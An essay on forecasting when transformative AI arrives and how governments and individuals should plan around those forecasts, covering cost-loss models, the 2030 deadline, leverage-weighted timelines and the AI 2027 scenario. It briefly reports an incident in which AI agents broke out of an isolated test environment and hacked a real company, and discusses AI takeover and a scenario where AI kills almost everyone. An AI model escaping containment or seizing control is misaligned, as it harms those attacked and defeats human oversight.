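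Planners can also split a decision into stages. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 if AI arrives before the deadline, which has a 9% chance. Under the simple rule, the government would not buy it, because the average loss is only 9. But suppose the government can pay 1 for design work now and decide in a year whether to pay the other 9. There is a one-in-four chance that evidence will have raised the probability to 30% by then; otherwise, it will have lowered it to 2%. The government would finish the safeguard in the first case and stop in the second. On average, it would pay 1 for design and 2.25 to finish the safeguard, and lose 1.5 from AI arriving after it had stopped, for a total of 4.75. That is about half the average cost of either buying the whole safeguard now or doing nothing. To calculate this, the government needs to know how much its probability might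 change in a year, as well as the current 9%.

The loss may also depend on the date. For example, AI might cause a loss of $20 billion if it arrived before 2030, $10 billion from 2030 to 2034, and $5 billion later, because other defences improve in the meantime. The average loss is then $7.7 billion on the narrowest curve, $9.1 billion on the example curve and $10.1 billion on the widest. A safeguard that costs $9 billion and prevents the whole loss would be worth buying on the example and widest curves. Calculating the average loss requires the cumulative probabilities of arrival by the start of 2030 and by the start of 2035.

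A government whose preparations have different lead times can use a short list of probabilities, such as the chances of arrival by the start of 2028, 2030, 2032 and 2035. Those four numbers would cover a recruitment drive that takes one year, a law that takes three, a factory that takes five and a research programme that takes eight. A planner could estimate the chances for dates in between.

### Where 2030 comes from

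Earlier forecasters used other dates. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He put it at more than 10% within fifteen years (by 2036), roughly 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

The main argument for treating 2030 as special is that the growth behind recent AI progress can't continue much beyond that date. Dwarkesh Patel gave the same argument for expecting a long delay if AGI doesn't come soon. Benjamin Todd makes the case in more detail in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. Todd defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. The computing power available for AI has been growing about threefold a year, partly because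 AI has taken a rising share of the world's most advanced chips. That share is now around half, so it can double only once more. After that, growth depends on new factories and on lithography machines from a single company, ASML. Todd estimates that chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips also improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year, and progress that used to take two years would take three to five.

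Electricity and people could run short at about the same time. AI chips are on course to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a tenfold expansion from there would need at least 40%. Steady progress in algorithms also needs ever more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no company can repeat that many times. If growth in both computing power and the number of researchers slows sharply, Todd expects two years of progress to take five to seven years. AI might instead earn enough money, or do enough of the research itself, to get past these limits. Todd expects to find out which will happen between 2028 and 2032. Like Patel, he thinks the yearly chance of reaching AGI will fall substantially if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

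If this argument about the hazard is right, a deadline around 2030 separates two different periods. But the start of 2030 falls in the middle of Todd's window, so someone persuaded by the argument should ask for the chance of arrival by the end of 2032. The limits may also ease. Todd notes that the chipmaker TSMC, which has spent only $150 billion on new capacity in five years, could spend far more if AI brought in trillions of dollars, and that AI companies could pay two or three times as much for power.

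Todd's own odds imply that the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving drops noticeably but fairly gently if the fast scenario doesn't happen. They are 40% for a fast scenario, 30% for a medium one in which transformative AI arrives before 2036, and 30% for everything else. If the fast scenario means arrival by the end of 2029, the chance of arrival in a given year, assuming it hasn't already happened, averages about 15% until then and about 11% from 2030 to 2035. Todd warns that the odds can move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day".

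The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also puts a boundary at about 2030. It concludes that the computing power behind the largest AI models could grow 125-fold by then without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data, and that progress beyond 2030 is even harder to forecast. The date partly reflects the question researchers asked. Epoch AI's article on these limits, which Todd recommends, is called *Can scaling continue through 2030?* Evidence that growth can last until 2030 doesn't show that it will stop then.

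### Official scenarios without probabilities

Governments mostly use 2030 as the end of a planning period. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, describe four scenarios:

- Progress stalls, and AI in 2030 is about as capable as in 2025.
- Progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant for clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days.
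- Progress continues, and AI can do many professional computer-based tasks that take people a month.
- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopted these scenarios. Neither document assigns them probabilities, and Hobbs and colleagues explain that the uncertainty is too great to do so. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, but with low confidence, and considered a much wider range plausible. The Safety Report says that experts have reached little consensus on the most likely path and calls for contingency planning across several scenarios.

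The UK made the same choice. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives departments five scenarios, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", to test their policies against. It puts likelihoods "outside the scope" and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty this deep. None of the three documents ties a specific measure to AI arriving before 2030.

Scenarios without probabilities are useful for finding plans that work in all of them, or that fail badly in one. They aren't enough for a decision like the one about the emergency unit, which is worth funding only if progress is very fast. A department with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 has to decide whether "Take-Off" is more than 10% likely. It would fund the unit if it treated the five scenarios as equally likely, which gives "Take-Off" a 20% chance, but not if it dismissed "Take-Off" as far-fetched. Either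 way, the department would be relying on a probability that nobody had written down or checked.

Leaving out probabilities also makes a set of scenarios harder to update. The OECD paper used information up to October 2025, and in its first scenario progress largely halts after 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, by September 2026 AI systems had a 50% success rate on software and research tasks that take experts more than 16 hours, and the length of such tasks was doubling every four months. Hobbs and colleagues allow that a halt could still come later, but the scenario as written has already proved wrong. If the scenarios had probabilities, readers could see how much probability to shift to the other three.

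### A round date, and one that keeps getting closer

A 2030 deadline can exaggerate the difference between AI that arrives just before it and AI that arrives just after, since nothing will change overnight on 31 December 2029. An emergency unit that closes on that date is useless against AI that arrives a week later. If a budget or contract sets the closing date, the cutoff is real and the forecast should use the same date. If someone chose 2030 only because it is a round number, it is better to look at the dates on either side. On the example curve, the chance of arrival is 12% by the middle of 2029, 16% by the start of 2030 and 20% by the middle of 2030. All three are above a 10% threshold. With a 15% threshold, the decision would depend on which date was chosen, which suggests that the forecast alone can't settle it.

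"By 2030" can mean before the year starts or before it ends. On the example curve, the probabilities are 16% for the first meaning and 24% for the second. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolate some of their trends to the middle of 2030.

A fixed date also gets closer every year. The Government Office for Science first developed its scenarios in 2023, when 2030 was seven years away, and kept that date in the June 2026 edition. By December 2026 it was three years away. Some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, already give chances of arrival before 2028.

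As the deadline gets closer, the probability that AI arrives before it falls, even if the forecaster learns nothing new. The table shows this for the example curve, assuming AI has still not arrived by each date.

| Date of the forecast | Chance before 2030 | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 16% | 16% |
| January 2028 | 15% | 23% |
| January 2029 | 9% | 26% |

The danger is fading for the emergency unit, which closes at the end of 2029. But it is growing for a three-year preparation, because the finishing date moves back each year that nobody starts it. The chance that the preparation comes too late rises from 16% to 26%, and a reader who follows only the middle column would miss this. Preparations with a fixed lead time therefore need a rolling deadline, such as "within three years". Fixed dates are better for scoring forecasts, and a forecaster can easily publish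 both.

### What has to arrive

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), show how much a milestone's definition can matter. Their example is a Metaculus forecast that, at the time, gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought that definition was too weak to have much bearing on policy.

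Whether the official scenarios include AGI by 2030 also depends on how AGI is defined. Three of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios include it if AGI means AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version of AGI that also equals people at physical work, and even their fastest main scenario does not meet that standard.

Forecasters using the cost-loss model don't have to decide what AGI is, because the event they need to forecast is whatever causes the loss. An agency that worries about autonomous cyberattacks should ask when AI could carry them out, and an employment ministry should ask when AI could replace a given share of office workers.

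In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that no capability threshold, however defined, will be an event that businesses or policymakers can act on. If the effects of AI depend on how people put it to use, the loss comes some time after the milestone. Even a one-year lag changes the decision about the emergency unit, because harm before 2030 would then require AI to arrive before 2029. The chance of that on the example curve is 8%, below the 10% threshold. With a two-year lag, the chance is 2%.

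The length of the lag would depend on the harm. Job losses require employers to adopt the technology, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes many sectors where adoption is slow. Cyberattacks can come much sooner because they don't require such adoption. 80,000 Hours recounts that in the Hugging Face incident of 2026, a large team of AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked a real company.

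### Whether the probabilities are reliable enough

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that a government owes the public a justification for costly policies, and that nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI. An insurer can point to past accidents, and an astronomer can use a physical model of asteroid impacts. Extinction from AI has no comparable cases and no trusted model, so forecasters have only their own judgment. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the expert forecasters put it close to zero. Estimates near the top and bottom of the range differed by at least a factor of 100.

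A good track record is little evidence that a forecaster's very small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

These arguments are about extinction and are weaker against forecasts of when AI will reach some capability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call such forecasts "more achievable and meaningful". Events with a 10% or 20% chance happen often enough for forecasters to build a track record across many milestones, and a wrong forecast usually has smaller consequences.

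However, two recent forecasts of AI progress were years too slow, even though each concerned a clearly defined milestone on a familiar test. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had nearly reached the maximum score by September 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a group of experts who saw only an even chance of AI reaching 75% on the easier, undergraduate-level problems by 2030. A single benchmark is weak evidence about AGI, but an error this large in the estimated chance of AGI before 2030 could easily reverse a decision.

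Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that policymakers will rely on beliefs about the future whether or not they state them as numbers. Words like "negligible" mean different things to different people, and a number lets others see when a forecaster has changed their mind. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, gives the example of its forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine, which was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, less than two weeks before the invasion. Respected publications were still running articles saying it wouldn't happen. This is one success picked out afterwards, but it shows that forecasters can learn something useful about an event with few precedents.

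The cost-loss model also reduces the precision that a decision needs, since the government only has to know whether the probability is above or below C/L. Todd's 40% for the fast scenario could be anything from 15% to 65% on a different day. The emergency unit, with its threshold of 10%, would be worth paying for anywhere in that range. With a threshold of 30%, the decision would depend on where in the range the probability fell. The decision can also depend on whose forecast the government uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study on the chance that AI will soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records. A safeguard against that outcome with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 would be worth buying on the specialists' median but not on the superforecasters'.

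Mistakes also cost little when the true probability, p, is near the threshold. On average, the wrong choice costs |p − C/L| × L more than the right one. Refusing the emergency unit costs the government an average of $0.2 billion more than approving it if the true probability is 12%, and $3 billion more if it is 40%.

The model is least helpful when L is enormous. If the loss is human extinction, C/L is close to zero for almost any measure, so almost any probability seems to justify the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager. In such cases, the decision depends on whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. Their objection is strongest here because no track record can show which forecaster is right.

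They would rather have governments adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. There may be many such policies. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, find that two camps with very different long-term expectations largely agree on near-term policy priorities. But the emergency unit is worth its cost only if AI arrives early. A government that refuses to estimate the probability of early arrival still has to decide whether to fund the unit, and if it declines, it is acting as if the chance were below 10%.

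## Planning models that weight some arrival years more than others

An emergency unit that closes in 2029 is useful only if AI arrives early. But most people who work on the effects of AI can choose between projects that would produce results within a year and projects that would take a decade. In 2026 several writers proposed ways to make this choice. Most of the proposals start from the probability of each arrival year and give some years extra weight, because the same effort may do more good if AI arrives then. Writers on AI risk call this effect leverage.

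### Planning over the whole distribution

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord advises planning for every date that has a real chance of being right. Ord forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Plans that come to fruition after it arrives are likely to be disrupted, so its arrival serves as a rough deadline. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

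Ord expects governments to misuse such a wide range in two ways. One minister might pick whichever date is most convenient, on the grounds that experts find it credible. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Another minister might wait for the uncertainty to clear up, but it probably won't until transformative AI is almost here, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

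Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this, while people who already work on AI risk may do too much. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a team named Short Timelines Special Projects.

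Ord's main example of a long project is a book. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival, Ord assumed there was no time to write another. A book takes about five years to have an effect, including the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it, wait for publication and let readers respond. But Ord sees only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had if AI were no concern. It is still a better choice than a project with immediate benefits if, before that 20% discount, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good.

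With the example curve, the chance of arrival within five years is 32%, so the book keeps 68% of its value and has to be about 1.5 times as good as the immediate project to be worth choosing. This assumes that all of the book's value comes at the five-year mark. If the value came evenly over the ten years after that, and stopped when AI arrived, the book would keep only 43%.

Some long projects can easily overcome a discount of that size. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since, and Ord estimates that they have had thousands of times as much impact as one donor would have had alone. Few new organisations do as well, and an example chosen by its founder after it succeeded is not representative. More generally, Ord guesses that if someone's best option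 takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best option about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives early.

A distant arrival date also affects which plans make sense. If AI arrives in 2028, the US president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as now. By 2035 other companies may lead, China may have built its own advanced chip industry, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Ord therefore advises people to rely less on plans tailored to today's politics, and to be slower to compromise their values to please whoever is currently in charge. Arrival in 2028 and arrival in 2045 require different preparations, so a planner who prepares only for the median year may be ready for neither.

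### A master's degree, calculated four ways

Trevor Levin, who works on US AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, turns Ord's advice into a calculation in *Timelines to what?* (2026). Levin considers someone choosing between a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 and starting an entry-level policy job straight away. Levin assumes that the degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective through 2036, and ignores anything useful the student does during the degree.

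Suppose the planner uses only a median, which falls at the end of 2033. Starting now gives seven years of work before AI arrives. Taking the degree gives five years, each worth 1.4 years of work without it, so the two options tie at seven.

When Levin uses a distribution of arrival dates, divided into four-year blocks that roughly match presidential terms, taking the degree first is barely better than starting now. The same is true for the example curve. By the end of 2036, someone who starts now can expect to complete 7.00 years of work before AI arrives, and someone who takes the degree first can expect the equivalent of 7.08. But the margin is so small that a different curve can reverse the result. If the median is at the end of 2033, as in Levin's first calculation, and the spread is still 1, starting now is better, by 6.61 to 6.55.

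Levin then replaces the arrival date with "decision importance." Arrival is a poor deadline because people make some of the most important decisions about AI before it arrives and others afterwards. Before arrival, governments and companies decide how to build the technology and what risks to take. If humanity survives those risks, it still has to decide what to do with the technology. So Levin asks what share of the important decisions will fall in each period.

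The shares of importance come from a conversation in which Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, endorsed them. They are 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% later. Half of the importance therefore falls after about the start of 2035. Levin reports that Greenblatt's median for the full automation of AI research is March 2031, almost four years earlier.

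With these shares, the degree is more clearly the better choice. Starting now covers all the decisions up to 2036, for a score of 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. The student misses the first 15 points but gets 1.4 times the other 45, for a score of 63. Both scores leave out the 40 points after 2036, which are the same either way.

Finally, Levin multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage, assuming that effort does three times as much good before 2029 as from 2029 to 2036, and a third as much after 2036.

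| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |
| Total | 100% | | 103.3 | 100% |

Dividing each product by the total gives the final shares, which Levin calls the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". The period before 2029 had the smallest share and now has the largest. Starting work now scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree still scores only 63. The degree would have to double the student's effectiveness, instead of raising it by 40%, to break even.

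One weakness is that the shares describe when people will make decisions, while Levin says the multipliers apply to futures in which AI comes early or late. A law passed in 2028 belongs in the first row even if AI doesn't arrive until 2040. The threefold multiplier is reasonable for that law if few people are working on AI policy in 2028, but not if the multiplier depends on AI arriving soon.

### Acting on the 30th percentile

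A simpler proposal is to keep the original distribution and choose an earlier date from it. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists reasons to focus on earlier arrival and reasons to focus on later arrival, finds the former somewhat stronger, and suggests that "we should perhaps be focusing on 30th percentile timelines". On the example curve, the 30th percentile is in late September 2031, more than three years before the median. It is in February 2033 with a spread of 0.5 and in August 2030 with a spread of 1.5.

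Under the percentile rule, choosing the 30th percentile treats a forecast that is a year too late as about 2.3 times as bad as one that is a year too early. Delaney doesn't give a ratio, but Delaney's reasons are about leverage, so it is more natural to read 2.3 as how much more good effort does if AI arrives early. Suppose effort does r times as much good if AI arrives before some date as it does if AI arrives later. If we multiply the probabilities of the earlier arrivals by r, that date becomes the new median when r × F = 1 − F, where F is the original chance of arrival by then. The percentile rule uses the same equation, so the 30th percentile again implies a ratio of about 2.3.

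Levin's multipliers give nearly the same date. Applied directly to the example curve, they move the median from January 2035 to June 2031, the original curve's 28th percentile. The agreement is weak evidence that either writer is right, because both rely on many of the same arguments about leverage.

Treating the 30th percentile as a deadline can lead to bad decisions. A book that takes five years and is begun in January 2027 would take effect in January 2032, about three months after the example curve's 30th percentile in September 2031. A planner using that deadline would reject the book, even though it has a 68% chance of being in time and might be several times as valuable as any quicker project. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and says that in theory one should weigh an action's effects across all timelines.

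Delaney also thinks that different people should focus on different arrival dates, even if they agree on the forecast. Employees of AI companies and senior officials can do the most if AI comes very soon, while high-school students should prepare for a later arrival. The best date to focus on also depends on the type of work. Policy inside AI companies can matter within months, US government policy matters on almost any timeline, and domestic policy in China matters more on longer ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for policymakers, similarly recommends matching the timing of a response to its domain, and warns that many preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

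A single percentile is therefore most useful as a rough guide to where a whole field should direct its effort on average. Even that use requires knowing where the effort goes now. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more, while Levin suspects that the present allocation is not far from the leverage-weighted shares. Delaney notes that the present allocation would be interesting to measure.

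### The case that early arrival has more leverage

Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines, partly because of how probable they are. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The other reason is that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage. Few people are working on the problem now, and world leaders and others will probably join in if AI takes longer. It is also easier to design safeguards for systems, companies and governments that already exist, and people tend to think more clearly about concrete, near-term problems than about distant ones.

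Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and expects work aimed at late arrival to help less if AI comes early. For example, a technique for monitoring today's models might still help in 2035, but a plan for the politics of 2035 can't help in 2028. Delaney adds that someone who prepares for early arrival and turns out to be wrong has time to change course. This flexibility has limits, because nobody can build a large movement or a new research field at the last minute. Another reader of Ord's essay doubted that focusing on early arrival is so harmless, because AI companies have used the prospect of early arrival to justify advancing the technology themselves.

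Greenblatt's remaining argument is that early arrival is more dangerous, and that most safety work does more good where the danger is greater. Delaney calls this "firefighting" and suggests that if the overall danger is fairly low, the median catastrophe might come at about the 20th percentile of arrival dates. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if AI arrives before 2030, 10% if it arrives from 2030 to 2034, and 5% if it arrives later. On the example curve, the total risk is then 11%. Arrival before 2030 has only a 16% chance but accounts for nearly half of that risk. Among the futures that end in catastrophe, the median arrival date is August 2030, the 21st percentile of the original curve.

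Extra effort doesn't always help more in more dangerous futures. If catastrophe is almost certain when AI arrives early, effort aimed at those futures may be wasted. Delaney refers to a model in which the chance of success rises with effort along an S-shaped logistic curve. In that model, a little extra effort raises the chance of success, p, by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.0475 when p is 5% or 95%.

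An optimist might put the chance of success at 50% if AI arrives early and 95% if it arrives late. A pessimist might put it at 5% if AI arrives early and 50% if it arrives late. By the optimist's estimates, the same effort does about five times as much good if AI arrives early, while by the pessimist's it does about five times as much good if AI arrives late. So two people could agree on the whole forecast and on early arrival being more dangerous, and still reach opposite conclusions about which years to prepare for.

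### The case against a general rule

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, questions the assumption that early arrival deserves extra weight. They compare three futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and ask how much good a given effort would do in each, leaving aside how likely each one is.

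Work to prepare for advanced AI can have two kinds of benefit. The first comes from making an AI takeover less likely, and equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover. The second comes from improving that future, for example by preventing an AI-assisted coup, and equals the improvement multiplied by the chance that there is no takeover. Arguments for focusing on early arrival usually consider only the reduction in risk and leave out the value of the future without a takeover.

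To estimate that value, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed the chances of meeting four conditions and multiplied them. Civilisation has to avoid an extreme concentration of power, avoid other catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics, give power to people with good enough values, and avoid later failures of moral reflection or cooperation. Taylor's estimates for a 2027 arrival were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. For 2035 they were 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which multiply to 0.27. If AI arrives in 2035, the world has more time to prepare, and both writers expect progress to be slower and more manageable after AI has automated its own research.

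The future is therefore worth 1.29 times as much if advanced AI arrives in 2035 as if it arrives in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 future would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 future.

The advantage stops growing before 2045. Both writers put the value for that year well below the value for 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. They report 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 estimate, though the four probabilities they list multiply to 0.16. The value for 2035 is highest with either number.

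More time also allows a movement to grow. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. An increase of this size could cancel a threefold advantage for early arrival, but only if each extra researcher or dollar did as much good as the earlier ones. MacAskill and Taylor expect the best opportunities to become scarcer, partly because governments and other funders will have taken some of them.

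They give different advice to different people. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and want to prevent a takeover should focus on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range. Funders should focus on the longer end, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2028. People who want to improve the future in other ways should focus on arrival after more than ten years, when a takeover is less likely to undo their work. Greenblatt called this last point the most persuasive argument against focusing on early arrival, but did not accept it.

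The two sides are closer than their titles and headlines suggest. Both would advise an experienced safety researcher to prepare for early arrival. They disagree more about what to advise donors, students and people whose main concern isn't a takeover, and using one percentile for everyone would hide that disagreement.

### How far the guesses move the answer

Most of the inputs to these models are guesses. Levin took the leverage multipliers from the median answers to a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and warns that they may be "totally wrong". The shares of decision importance are one person's rough judgement from a conversation. The 40% benefit from the degree is an assumption for the example. MacAskill and Taylor call several of their numbers "illegible guesses" and say that if they had made the estimates on another day, they could easily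 have put the highest value on early arrival.

The next table shows Levin's example with different multipliers. The median is the date that divides the final weights in half, assuming the weight is spread evenly within each period.

| Leverage before 2029 | Leverage after 2036 | Share before 2029 | Weighted median | Start now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 44% | January 2030 | 90 | 63 |
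| 1.5 | 1/3 | 28% | November 2031 | 67.5 | 63 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 20% | June 2032 | 60 | 63 |
| 3 | 1 | 35% | March 2032 | 90 | 63 |
| 1 | 1 | 15% | January 2035 | 60 | 63 |

Halving the multiplier from 3 to 1.5 still favors starting now, but reduces its lead from 27 points to 4.5. Without the multiplier, the degree is the better option. The two options tie at a multiplier of 1.2, so skipping this particular degree is the better choice for anyone who thinks effort before 2029 is even 25% more valuable than effort in the following years.

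The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the degree, because the degree has no effect after 2036. But discounting those years moves the median from January 2035 to June 2032, even with no extra weight on the years before 2029. A funder considering a twenty-year project should therefore worry more about the multiplier of 1/3 than about the multiplier of 3.

MacAskill and Taylor's estimates would lower the early multiplier without removing it. If the threefold advantage refers only to reducing the risk of takeover, dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 leaves an advantage of 2.3 or 1.9, so the degree is still the worse choice. This adjustment is rough because their dates don't match Levin's periods exactly.

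The benefit of the investment can matter more than any of these weights. In a 2025 forum discussion, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote that people can gain roughly ten times as much leverage by investing in their careers, or in building organisations and movements. If two years of preparation made someone ten times as effective, they would score 450 in Levin's model even with the threefold multiplier, compared with 90 for starting now. Few master's degrees will make someone ten times as effective, but an error in estimating how much a project would achieve could easily affect the result more than the whole disagreement about timelines.

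### Whether a new forecast should change a plan

Todd was replying to a post by Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US and thinks people spend far too much time on forecasts. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argues that the danger has been close enough and serious enough for years, so most new forecasts are irrelevant to anyone with a strong plan. Elmore considers a plan too fragile if it has to change whenever a new model comes out. Elmore's example of a robust plan is campaigning to pause development of the most advanced models, which would be worthwhile across a wide range of arrival dates.

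Elmore has seen people abandon projects that might reach their peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. They acted as if work counted only if they finished it by the median date. But a project does good along the way, and there is an even chance that advanced AI will arrive after the median. Elmore makes a similar point about people who rule out a doctorate because it would take too long. A doctoral student already has some authority, some income and time to organise other students.

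That point matters for Levin's example, which gives the student no credit for work before graduation. Suppose the student produces a fifth of a full-time worker's output during the degree. With the early multiplier at 1.5, this adds 4.5 points to the degree's total, which then ties with starting now at 67.5.

Some replies to Elmore list decisions that do depend on the forecast. Levin, in an early version of the argument about decision importance, wanted to know whether the current US administration would make the most important decisions, because that affects which politicians campaigners should try to persuade. Donors need to know how quickly to spend their money. Safety researchers need to know whether the most dangerous systems will resemble today's. According to another reply, even a campaign for a pause depends on timing, because campaigners have to decide how fast to use up their money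 and volunteers. Elmore accepted that career planning is one of the better reasons to follow forecasts, but maintained that forecasts rarely affect which policies to campaign for.

Forecasts can change enough to matter. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised an estimate of the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Greenblatt also called these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they shift on further thought.

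Suppose the share of important decisions before 2029 doubled in the same way, from 15% to 30%, and the later shares shrank in proportion. Without leverage multipliers, the master's degree would go from narrowly winning, 63 to 60, to clearly losing, 52 to 67. With the threefold multiplier it was already losing, so the new forecast would not change the decision. The case for Ord's book is less sensitive to the forecast. If the chance of arrival within five years doubled from 20% to 40%, the book would keep 60% of its value instead of 80%, and an author whose next-best project was half as good would still do better to keep writing.

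## Published forecasts: the AI Futures Project from April 2025 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project has published modes, medians and percentiles for similar milestones since April 2025, so its record shows how these summaries changed and how some newspapers, bloggers and other readers interpreted them. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a detailed story in which AI automates coding in 2027, speeds up its own development, and about a year later reaches superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. AI kills almost everyone in 2030 in one ending, and in the other a company slows down and keeps its AI under control.

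The story's date was earlier than its authors' medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 at the time, and Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong forecasting record, had a median of 2031. The foreword made a much looser claim, calling it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, but the only date in the title was 2027.

### Why the scenario used 2027

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the authors began their first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because of a new analysis by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that they kept the old date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's "modal prediction (and because it would be annoying to change)".

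Lifland gave similar reasons in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and that everyone on the team saw 2027 as the modal year or close to it. He added that one could debate whether the scenario's timing represented the median or the mode.

Alexander suggested a third reading, as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about 80% of the futures the team considered likely. Counted from the earliest date, that is the 20th percentile, so the team gave AI about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that fast. This number is more useful than "most likely year", but it appeared in a blog post, not in the title.

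A story that follows the most likely event at every step can also be unlikely as a whole. Lifland gave the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include it, but it has a 63% chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises.

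In a later forum discussion, a reader called it "a bit disingenuous" to use the most likely year when the authors' medians were 2028 and 2031, and would have chosen 2029 or 2030. One of the scenario's authors replied that using the mode is fair if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. The mode of the example curve, at the 16th percentile, is just inside that range, while the mode of the curve with spread 1.5, at the 7th, is outside it. Alexander's estimate would put 2027 inside the range.

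Another participant compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone might expect a project to take six months, but the steps they write out add up to only four. The other two months are for delays they can't name in advance. On this view, the 2027 date assumes that nothing in particular goes wrong, and the medians allow for unknown delays. The first reader replied that "roughly as expected" should then mean a date between 2028 and 2031, and worried that the public would dismiss the authors once 2027 had passed. The other participant answered that it can be just as prudent to warn people about a danger that may come sooner than they expect, even if its chance is below 50%.

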